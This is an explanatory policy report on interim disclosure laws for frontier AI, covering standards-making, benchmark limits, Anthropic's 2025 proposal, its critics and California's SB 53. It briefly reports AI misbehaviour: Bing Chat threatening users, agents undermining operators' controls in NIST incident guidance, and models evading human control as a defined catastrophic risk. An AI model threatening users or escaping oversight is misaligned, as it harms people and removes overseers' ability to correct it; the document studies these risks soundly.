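# Interim transparency rules for frontier AI: whether disclosure can bridge the gap until safety standards and evaluation methods are agreed

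## What frontier AI safety standards and evaluation methods are, and what is missing

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. One system can answer questions, write software and, when it runs as an "agent", plan and carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Governments worry about a few severe risks, chiefly that these models will help people make biological or chemical weapons, help attackers break into computer networks, or escape their operators' control. Developers, governments and researchers have not yet agreed how to tell whether a model is safe enough to release.

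Some lawmakers have responded with interim transparency obligations. These legally require developers to disclose their safety practices, test results or incidents, even though no agreed standard yet sets how good those practices or results must be. Supporters see disclosure as a bridge to stronger rules, while critics expect it to entrench weak norms and delay those rules.

Lawmakers usually define which models such a law covers by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. US state laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure that a since-revoked US executive order had used for its reporting thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" from 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of that figure. Training compute is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for what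 the finished model can do, which someone still has to evaluate.

### Standards, evaluations and the documents developers write

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. A safety standard is an agreed written requirement for judging whether a model or a developer's practice is adequate. "Agreed" has a fairly strict meaning here. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, quotes the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". NIST's own AI publications are voluntary guidelines that the agency can issue without anyone else's vote, so they fall outside that definition.

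Car safety shows how testing, standards and regulation can work together. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) draws a comparison with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars with dummies aboard into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. For frontier AI, a standard would set the requirements and an evaluation would measure the model against them. An independent auditor would check the developer's work, and a regulator would act on the result, for instance by holding back a release.

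Developers currently write most of the relevant documents themselves. A safety framework is a company's published account of how it will assess and reduce severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has sections on how the company decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced such a framework by November of that year. A system card is a narrower document that the developer publishes with a particular model, summarising the testing, the results and the safeguards applied.

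These documents are useful, but each company sets the standards it has to meet, and sometimes leaves them undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Anthropic's policy on a group of capabilities that could pose serious risks, for which "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". Anthropic planned to keep assessing the risks and settle both in a later version. That is candid, and probably sensible while the science is unsettled, but it gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to. Many of the measures in these frameworks are also voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content, and worst on securing model weights, the files of numbers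 that make up a trained model.

Other industries have older, better tested standards to borrow from. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared company frameworks with risk-management standards of the kind long used in medical devices and aviation, and found that the frameworks lacked the standards' common structure and vocabulary. It also found that existing AI risk standards were written for systems that predate general-purpose models, and that standards bodies update their texts less often than companies do.

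### A worked example: help with chemical weapons

A developer can already tell a regulator quite a lot about whether a new model would help an untrained person make a chemical weapon. One available test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the answers right, and that the best model got about 67% right.

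Imagine, then, a system card that gives the new model's score as 67%. Is that a pass or a fail?

Nobody outside the company could say, first because there is no agreed test. DualChem is one of several possible tests, and a second developer could use different questions and also report a chemistry score. Scale has good reason to keep the questions private, because models learn widely distributed tests and their scores then mean little. But this prevents outsiders from checking how well the questions track the danger. The score is also only a proxy for what the regulator cares about, which testers call "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the person already knows. Comparing novices who have the model with novices who do not would measure uplift more directly.

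There is also no agreed safety threshold. Chemistry is "dual-use" because the same synthesis process can yield a useful material or a harmful one. A high score is therefore consistent with a model being a good laboratory assistant or a dangerous one. Scale also found that models answered questions in most scenarios even when they recognised them as potentially dual-use, and that they did not refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low. A standard would have to specify what combination of knowledge and refusal is acceptable. DualChem's 50% average and 67% maximum describe how current models perform and are not safety limits.

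Test conditions can change the result as much as the model does. A developer might test the finished product with its filters on, or the underlying model without them. The model might have web search and laboratory software or no tools at all, and one attempt or a hundred. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often reduce or remove safeguards before sending models to the US government for national security tests. This helps testers find out what a model can do, but not what a member of the public could get from it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools and surrounding software, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. These disclosures would let readers see when two scores are not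 comparable, but the list does not settle which conditions a developer must use.

Biological weapons raise the same difficulties as chemical weapons, and NIST's draft guidelines on misuse cover both in a single appendix. AI agents may be even harder to evaluate. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when the task is booking a flight. Older methods check whether the agent booked the right flight and can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

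Technical guidance on running tests is more developed than guidance on interpreting the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of a draft, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document for evaluators. It doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, probe safeguards or interpret results, so an evaluator who followed it would get a more reliable score but still not know whether that score was cause for concern. For the problems specific to testing agents, it refers readers to other sources.

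### How a formal standard is made, and how long it takes

ISO makes a standard in six stages. First, the national standards bodies on the relevant committee vote on a proposal over three months. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five members must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group then writes drafts until its experts agree. Next, the committee comments and votes on a committee draft, repeating this until it reaches consensus. All of ISO's national members then vote on the text over another three months. It passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. After a final two-month yes-or-no ballot that requires the same majorities, ISO publishes the standard.

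The three fixed-length ballots alone take eight months. Under an ISO handbook (2020), committees can choose a target of 18, 24 or 36 months for the whole process up to publication, but a divided committee can miss it. Other standards bodies follow broadly the same process. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* says that they generally review a finished standard at least once every five years, and that AI standards will probably need quicker revision.

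In April 2026, Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. Counting from that month, it would be finished in October 2027 on the fastest track and April 2029 on the slowest. Guidelines can also be slow, even though they need no international ballot. NIST took comments on the second draft of its misuse guidelines until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and no final version appears to have followed. Scale and the government centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and did not have their first benchmark until well over a year later.

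Developers release new models faster than standards bodies can publish standards. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, Edwards reports, some of them on unreleased models. By early July, federal officials had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. A committee that began work that day on ISO's quickest track would publish its standard in December 2027, and the standard would apply to models that no member had seen when the work began. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, calls formal processes such as ISO certification "sluggish" compared with the technology. That seems fair, though much of the delay comes from reaching the consensus that gives a standard its value.

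### What exists at the end of 2026

A joint committee of ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical technology, has produced dozens of AI standards. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company could meet it without anyone measuring whether its model helps with chemical weapons.

Neither ISO nor any American standards body appears to have published a standard specifically for frontier models. On 16 June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to join a new effort on frontier risk management, which is still at an early stage. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a framework for the whole risk management process, covering cyber and biological threats among others. The European standards meant to support the AI Act are late.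 *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries partly on whether they write national standards, take part in international ones and have arrangements for certification or testing. A country can score well on those criteria without having set a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

NIST has published more, but nearly all of it is in draft. Its misuse guidelines are in their second draft, and the first draft of its benchmark guidance came out in January 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a first draft on how organisations can design their own assessments, with comments open until 6 October. NIST is also trying to speed up formal standards by writing "zero drafts", early texts that it later hands to a standards body, where they must still go through the consensus process. The first, on public documentation of AI models and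 datasets, was open for comment until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The companion text on testing is at the outline stage, and NIST has decided that this text will not focus on specific test methods.

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for responding to incidents in which an AI agent, during training or testing, undermines its operators' controls without being instructed to. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps from watching for unexpected activity to notifying the government. The practices are voluntary and deal with what to do after something has gone wrong.

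NIST's ranking of topics helps to explain why so little is finished. Its March 2026 slides list terminology and testing methods among the subjects that are urgent and ready for standardisation. Test datasets and conformity assessment (the procedures for checking that a product or organisation meets a standard) rank a step lower, as subjects that need more scientific work first. In the chemical weapons example, the test dataset is the set of questions, and conformity assessment is the auditor's job.

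### The American testing centre

A small centre inside NIST does much of the US government's work on measurement. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, when an executive order had agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Under its mandate, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release.

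CAISI has skilled staff but little power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it, and that its tests had little influence on the decisions about Mythos and Fable. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a loan brought the 2026 total to about $15 million. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has roughly $80 million to $90 million, based on ratios given by Transformer and the Associated Press. The difference shows in the system cards for GPT 5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

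Secrecy is the more immediate obstacle to building a standard on the centre's results. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The halt may not have been complete, since the centre's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the middle of that month. But in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing research, had no permanent leader and had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Some critics feared political interference with its findings, while others thought the connection might bring it prominence and money. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that a separate White House framework for testing frontier models, final since August, was still unpublished on 10 September.

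NIST has also started a more open programme, in which anyone may submit a model for testing on data the model has not seen. The programme is voluntary and its first phase is small. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results.

### Four questions about a disclosure rule

A disclosure law cannot supply the missing threshold, but it might help people find one. How much it helps depends partly on whether outsiders learn anything new from it, such as a chemistry score that a company would have kept private rather than a safety framework already on its website. The law's usefulness also depends on whether anyone can check what the company disclosed. The 67% in the example is much more useful if an auditor can see the questions and repeat the test under the same conditions.

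It also matters whether the disclosures contributed to a standard. Several years of comparable scores and incident reports would give a drafting committee evidence to use, but somebody has to collect them in a common form and pass them on, and few companies will do that unprompted. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about whether lawmakers will later strengthen an interim rule, keep it or weaken it, which takes years to find out. Critics predict entrenchment, meaning that an interim rule makes a stronger successor less likely, delays it or weakens it, because companies have adapted to the weak rule and legislators believe they have dealt with the problem.

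## The 2025 proposal for disclosure first, and the case against it

Anthropic made a detailed case for an interim disclosure law in July 2025. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) is a short policy post with recommendations that Congress, a state legislature or an international body could adopt. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Industry, governments and academics are working on agreed safety standards and full evaluation methods, but finishing them could take "months to years".
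2. Developers will build very powerful models in the meantime, and the public needs some assurance about how they do it.
3. Governments can't fill the gap with rigid standards of their own, because evaluation methods go out of date within months.
4. The leading developers already publish much of what they do about safety, but nothing stops them from withdrawing it.
5. The law should therefore require disclosure now, and policymakers can use the results to decide whether to go further.

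The first and third premises are hard to reconcile. If methods keep going out of date within months, work on standards may never finish, leaving the interim period with no natural end. A standard could fix the outcome (how much help with a weapon is too much) and leave the test methods to guidance that changes often. Anthropic instead proposed light requirements that would adapt as a consensus on best practice emerged, but did not say who would decide when it had.

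### What Anthropic wanted the law to require

The law would cover only the largest developers. Anthropic suggested example thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, with regular reviews of the figures. Each covered company would write a safety framework addressing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harm from "misaligned" models, which act on their own in ways their developers did not intend.

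The company would put this framework on its website, without sensitive details, and certify that it was complying. It would also publish a system card when it deployed a model and update the card after any substantial revision to the model.

The proposal would make it illegal for a company to lie about its compliance. Existing whistleblower protections apply only when there is a legal violation to report, so the change would protect an employee who reported that the company had skipped its own tests and lied about it. Anthropic also wanted enforcement to focus on deliberate misconduct.

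The list does not include incident reporting, independent audits or a sunset clause, and it gives no regulator the power to reject a weak framework. A company that published a weak framework and followed it would comply fully.

Anthropic had a stake in the proposal. It already published a framework, as did Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the law would have required little change from it while binding competitors that published less. The argument could still be right, but its premises need checking against something other than Anthropic's own claims.

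### The evidence dilemma

A group of academics had reached a similar position three weeks earlier. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked for their advice in September 2024 after vetoing SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from deploying models that failed safety tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from an "evidence dilemma" described in an international scientific review. Rules made early on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in what models can do, possibly when it's too late to reduce the risk.

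Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules that produce evidence, such as those that require public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful events. They point to large gaps in what developers revealed in 2024, when major companies averaged 47% for openness about risks, 31% for how they reduced those risks, and 15% for their models' effects on the world.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the clearest argument for putting disclosure first. They separate "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. If nobody knows whether an additive is harmful, that is a decent reason to delay banning it and a good reason to list it on the label. They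 argue that ignorance about AI risks can likewise justify delaying substantive rules but makes process rules more urgent.

Casper and colleagues use Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in February 2023, to show what information is lost without disclosure rules. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it, so outside researchers learned little. Lawyers also commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later read the document to a jury. A duty to document would stop companies from following that advice, and Casper and colleagues expect developers to manage risks better if they know that courts and the public can read their risk assessments.

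But neither work supports relying on disclosure alone. Bommasani and colleagues write that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing tobacco companies that publicly cast doubt on the dangers of smoking while their own research confirmed them. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation, including registering models with the government, risk assessments by independent third parties, incident reports, and giving the authorities unredacted documents. Anthropic's proposal includes the publishing duties from this list but few of the outside checks.

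### How voluntary disclosure fared

Anthropic's fourth premise is that companies can withdraw what they disclose voluntarily. It is the easiest premise to test, because companies had been making voluntary promises for two years.

The White House announced the first set of voluntary commitments in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

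Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to say what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In February 2025, when the frameworks were due, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen had fallen short. That November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories still had not published a framework.

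The other twelve had published policies, but the contents varied. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that all twelve described safeguards for deployment. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight, fewer than half of the Seoul signatories, gave conditions for halting development.

System cards have a similar history. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, then published a six-page version three weeks later and a longer report in late June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 UK lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the model's testers. Part of the dispute was over when a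 model counts as deployed. Google had called the first release a "preview", but the lawmakers wanted a model to count as deployed once the public could use it. Because the commitments were voluntary, no court or regulator could decide who was right.

OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and gave that as its reason for publishing no safety report. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A law with its own definitions of "deploy" and "frontier model" would take these decisions away from the companies.

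The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, gives a broader picture, but its scores need careful reading. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) reported an average of 58 across 14 companies, up from 37 the previous October. Much of the rise came from reports that companies prepared for the index, with new information on about 16 indicators each. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), reported an average of 40. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5.

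Much of that fall may reflect changes in how disclosure was measured. The researchers had rewritten the indicators and added companies, and for six of the 13 companies they had to gather the information themselves. Better evidence of withdrawal comes from one company, AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that companies usually published test results but gave little detail on their methods, and that none adequately disclosed how far a model's training data overlapped with the questions used to test it.

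Companies have withdrawn disclosures, published them late and sometimes not published them at all, so the premise holds. But Anthropic went further and said a legal duty would ensure the disclosures "could not be withdrawn". A company legally required to keep a framework on its website may still be free to rewrite what the framework promises.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from seven outside experts, reports that by the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their most demanding promise, which was to pause on their own if they approached danger thresholds. Over the same period, as legal deadlines in the US and Europe drew near, those four companies and xAI published fuller frameworks. The institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the conduct it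 describes is on the public record.

### What a disclosure law leaves out

California passed its own disclosure law, SB 53, in September 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then published a memo calling the law a good first step for a state but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. The group found four things missing from the law, and Anthropic's proposal lacks them too.

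The proposal doesn't include verification. Officials would have to learn of a breach from the press, a whistleblower or their own suspicions, so the group expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. The proposal also sets no standard of adequacy, so a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it doesn't think they are important. A company could discard a commitment at any time by publishing a new version of its policy.

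The memo's third complaint is that Congress could be slow to update the law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix a law that becomes outdated, whereas Congress may need years even when everyone agrees on the change. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants a federal agency with the power to adjust which developers the law covers and what they must report. The memo's final complaint is that the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. The group wants federal experts to have the legal authority to step in during such emergencies.

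Only one of these gaps exists because the science is immature. Judging whether a framework is adequate requires a threshold that nobody has agreed on, although a law can partly address this by requiring "reasonable" safeguards and leaving courts to decide what that means. The other three gaps can be closed without such a threshold. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it said it would run, whether or not those were the right tests. An agency can widen a reporting form. An official with emergency powers has to judge one dangerous case, which is much easier than writing a rule for all of them. Anthropic's point that evaluation methods become outdated within months is therefore a fair reason to leave out detailed standards, but not to leave out audits.

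### Four routes to entrenchment

Legislators can add missing parts later, and supporters of disclosure first expect them to. Critics think that the interim rule itself makes this harder.

They worry partly that the developer's own practice will become the benchmark. Anthropic described its required framework as similar to the one it already had, and said that the law would "standardize industry best practices". A committee that later drafts a real standard will probably start from documents the companies wrote. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that official standards could draw on best practices in industry commitments. "Best practice" could then come to mean whatever most companies do. Courts could make this worse if judges compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers, as Casper and colleagues recommend, because a company may then be safe as long as it is no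 worse than the others.

Casper and colleagues expect the opposite, a race to the top in which poor practice stands out. The frameworks differ enough for this to be possible, and a drafting committee could pick the strictest version of each element. The transparency index offers some evidence on how companies respond to comparison, and it is not very encouraging. All five Frontier Model Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored ranked in the middle. The researchers attribute this to companies wanting to avoid a low ranking but having little incentive to earn a high one. xAI scored 14, at the bottom of the index, despite the prospect of being ranked.

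A second worry is that a state's floor could become a national ceiling if Congress copies a modest state law and bars states from going further. The tobacco history in the California report includes such a case, in which weaker federal regulation displaced stronger state efforts. A ceiling can also form without Congress. Nebhnani, a Georgetown student, argues in *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?* that disclosure becomes a ceiling when it changes nobody's behaviour and leads to no regulatory action. David Evan Harris, one of several policy experts quoted in the article, says SB 53's effectiveness will depend on whether the state offices receiving the reports are equipped to evaluate them.

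The reply is that a federal disclosure law would set a ceiling on state rules only if it included a clause overriding state law, which Congress could add to any federal rule or leave out. That is legally correct. Politically, though, a state law that the industry can accept gives Congress an easy text to copy, and Anthropic offered its proposal for both federal and state use without saying whether states could go beyond it.

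Disclosure rules may also lead lawmakers to feel they have dealt with the matter. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that a law like SB 53 would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". Bommasani and colleagues warn that chances to legislate do not last. They cite the Morris worm of 1988, a program that compromised between 5% and 10% of the machines on the internet within a day. The authorities convicted its author but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and these were effectively locked in by the time the internet had become a commercial network.

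This is hard to test for AI, because the claim is about what legislators would otherwise have done. Nebhnani describes California's SB 53 and its 2025 law on companion chatbots as retreats from stricter bills. But Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so the disclosure law did not displace it. Legislators in Illinois and Michigan introduced bills with audit requirements, which suggests that they, at least, did not think disclosure was enough.

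Some opponents of regulation have the opposite fear, that disclosure will gradually lead to tighter control. Casper and colleagues answer that tighter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded people to adopt them, which is what the evidence is for. This assumes that somebody reads the disclosures and acts on them, which Harris doubted.

The last route is through the way companies draft their frameworks. Once a company is legally answerable for keeping its promises, its lawyers have good reason to make them vague. A ban on false statements adds to the incentive, since it's difficult to make a false statement about complying with a sentence that requires nothing. METR quotes a line from xAI's framework about the thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which doesn't commit xAI to using them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that the fuller frameworks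 of 2026 sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

This mechanism has the most evidence behind it, although the evidence doesn't isolate the law as the cause. The voluntary frameworks were often vague too, and some of the companies that weakened their pause pledges made them conditional on what competitors did, which suggests commercial pressure at least as much as legal advice. Legislators can also limit the problem by requiring frameworks to include, for example, a measurable threshold for each risk and the name of the person who can stop a release, without deciding where the thresholds should be.

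### The objection that even disclosure is too much

Critics on the other side think even a disclosure law is an expensive mistake. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in the start-ups it wants to protect. They argue that a company with hundreds of lawyers can manage safety protocols, compelled disclosures and audits, but that these are onerous for a company with no lawyers. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law, after which profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. They also suggest that forcing developers to state positions on safety would burden free speech.

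The objection about small firms mostly does not apply to Anthropic's proposal. Perault and Ramaswamy were criticizing two broader bills, New York's RAISE Act and a California bill on discriminatory effects, and Anthropic's thresholds would exempt nearly every start-up. Casper and colleagues add that the biggest developers had already publicly committed to the most burdensome steps, such as risk assessments. Better thresholds would not resolve the speech objection, however, because it is a constitutional question.

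They also argue, more persuasively, that a developer required to write assessments of catastrophic harm may take people off routine safety problems that affect more users. They make this point about small developers, but large ones also have a limited number of safety researchers, and a law that made those researchers spend their time writing reports could leave the public slightly less safe.

Other opponents think that any new rule is premature. Martin Casado, a partner at the same firm, has argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* argues more generally that government should regulate AI "as little as possible" because officials will always lag behind the companies. Casado's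 condition is reasonable for a ban but close to circular for a disclosure law, because the companies hold much of the information needed to understand marginal risk.

### An illustrative model of the trade-off

A few lines of arithmetic show what the two sides would have to disagree about. The model is illustrative and its numbers are invented.

Let yearly harm be h<sub>0</sub> with no rule, h<sub>1</sub> with disclosure and h<sub>2</sub> once real standards apply. Without an interim rule, standards arrive after T years. With one, they arrive after T + d years, where d is the delay that entrenchment causes. Disclosure saves (h<sub>0</sub> − h<sub>1</sub>) in each of the first T years, and then costs (h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>) for each year of delay, because the public has only disclosure when it could have had standards. Disclosure therefore comes out ahead when

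(h<sub>0</sub> − h<sub>1</sub>)T > (h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>)d

If yearly harm is 10 with no rules, 9 with disclosure alone and 5 with a standard in force, and the standard takes three years, the slowest of ISO's target schedules, then disclosure prevents 1 unit of harm a year, or 3 in total. Each year that disclosure delays the standard adds 4 units, so a nine-month delay cancels the whole gain. Missing a single annual legislative session would add more harm than disclosure had prevented.

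The break-even delay is sensitive to how well disclosure works and how far off the standards are:

| Yearly harm with disclosure (h<sub>1</sub>) | Years until standards (T) | Delay that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 9 months |
| 9.5 | 3 | 4 months |
| 8 | 3 | 2 years |
| 9 | 1 | 3 months |
| 9 | 5 | 15 months |

Weak disclosure rules are therefore the most likely to prove a mistake. Audits lower h<sub>1</sub> and also reduce the harm from a given delay. If Perault and Ramaswamy are right about diverted effort, h<sub>1</sub> could exceed h<sub>0</sub>, and disclosure would then reduce total harm only if it brought standards forward. It might do that if drafting committees used the evidence it produced, in which case d would be negative. If standards came six months sooner in the original example, the saving would rise from 3 to 5.

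Besides delaying standards, entrenchment could weaken them or prevent them altogether. If standards arrive on time but are a little weaker, so that yearly harm falls only to 5.5, the extra harm of 0.5 a year cancels the gain of 3 in six years and continues to accumulate. If the interim rule creates some chance that standards never arrive, when they would otherwise have been certain to come in year three, a chance of about 11% is enough to cancel the benefit over ten years.

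The model also holds harm constant from year to year. If AI systems become more dangerous as they improve, the months that a delay adds at the end are more harmful than the months that disclosure covered at the start, so the tolerable delay is shorter.

All of these calculations against disclosure assume that standards were coming anyway. If they were not, the interim rule delays nothing and reduces losses over ten years from 100 to 90.

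## California's SB 53 and the dispute over OpenAI's safety framework

California had a disclosure law within three months of Anthropic's proposal. The state senate approved the final text of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. By September 2026 a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it at least three times, so there is now some evidence on how well such a law makes a developer keep its commitments.

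### Which developers the law covers

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The penalty clause and most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

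SB 53's revenue test is narrower than the one Anthropic proposed, because its threshold is higher and it has no alternative based on spending. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing is exempt from most of the law, however capable its model.

When Newsom signed the act, at least one existing model had probably been trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the act's threshold. Some early commentary claimed that none had, which would have meant the law applied to no developers. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a large training run gets perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and passes the threshold in 29 days. xAI built a cluster of that size in 2024 and used it to train Grok 3, released in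 February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training Grok 3 took four to five times the threshold.

The act's method of counting operations also covers more models than the commentary assumed. Developers must add the operations used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to those used in the original training run, and a developer becomes subject to the act when it starts a run that it intends to be large enough. Companies rarely publish their totals, so an outsider usually can't prove that a particular model qualifies. OpenAI has not used this as a defence in its public replies to the complaints against it.

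### What developers must publish, report and keep open

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, incidents, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. It must also cover how the company incorporates national and international standards. This is a sensible provision for an interim law, although few such standards exist yet for frontier models.

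These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

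An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The Assembly removed that requirement on 5 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The enacted text only requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties and, when it releases a model, to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, so a company that used none could comply by saying so.

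A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. For a smaller frontier developer, the report contains little more than basic product information, with the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It may put all of this in a system card.

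Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is developing or evaluating the model. A company would find it hard to argue that a "preview" open to the public falls within that exception, so the definition should settle the kind of dispute Google had with British lawmakers over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

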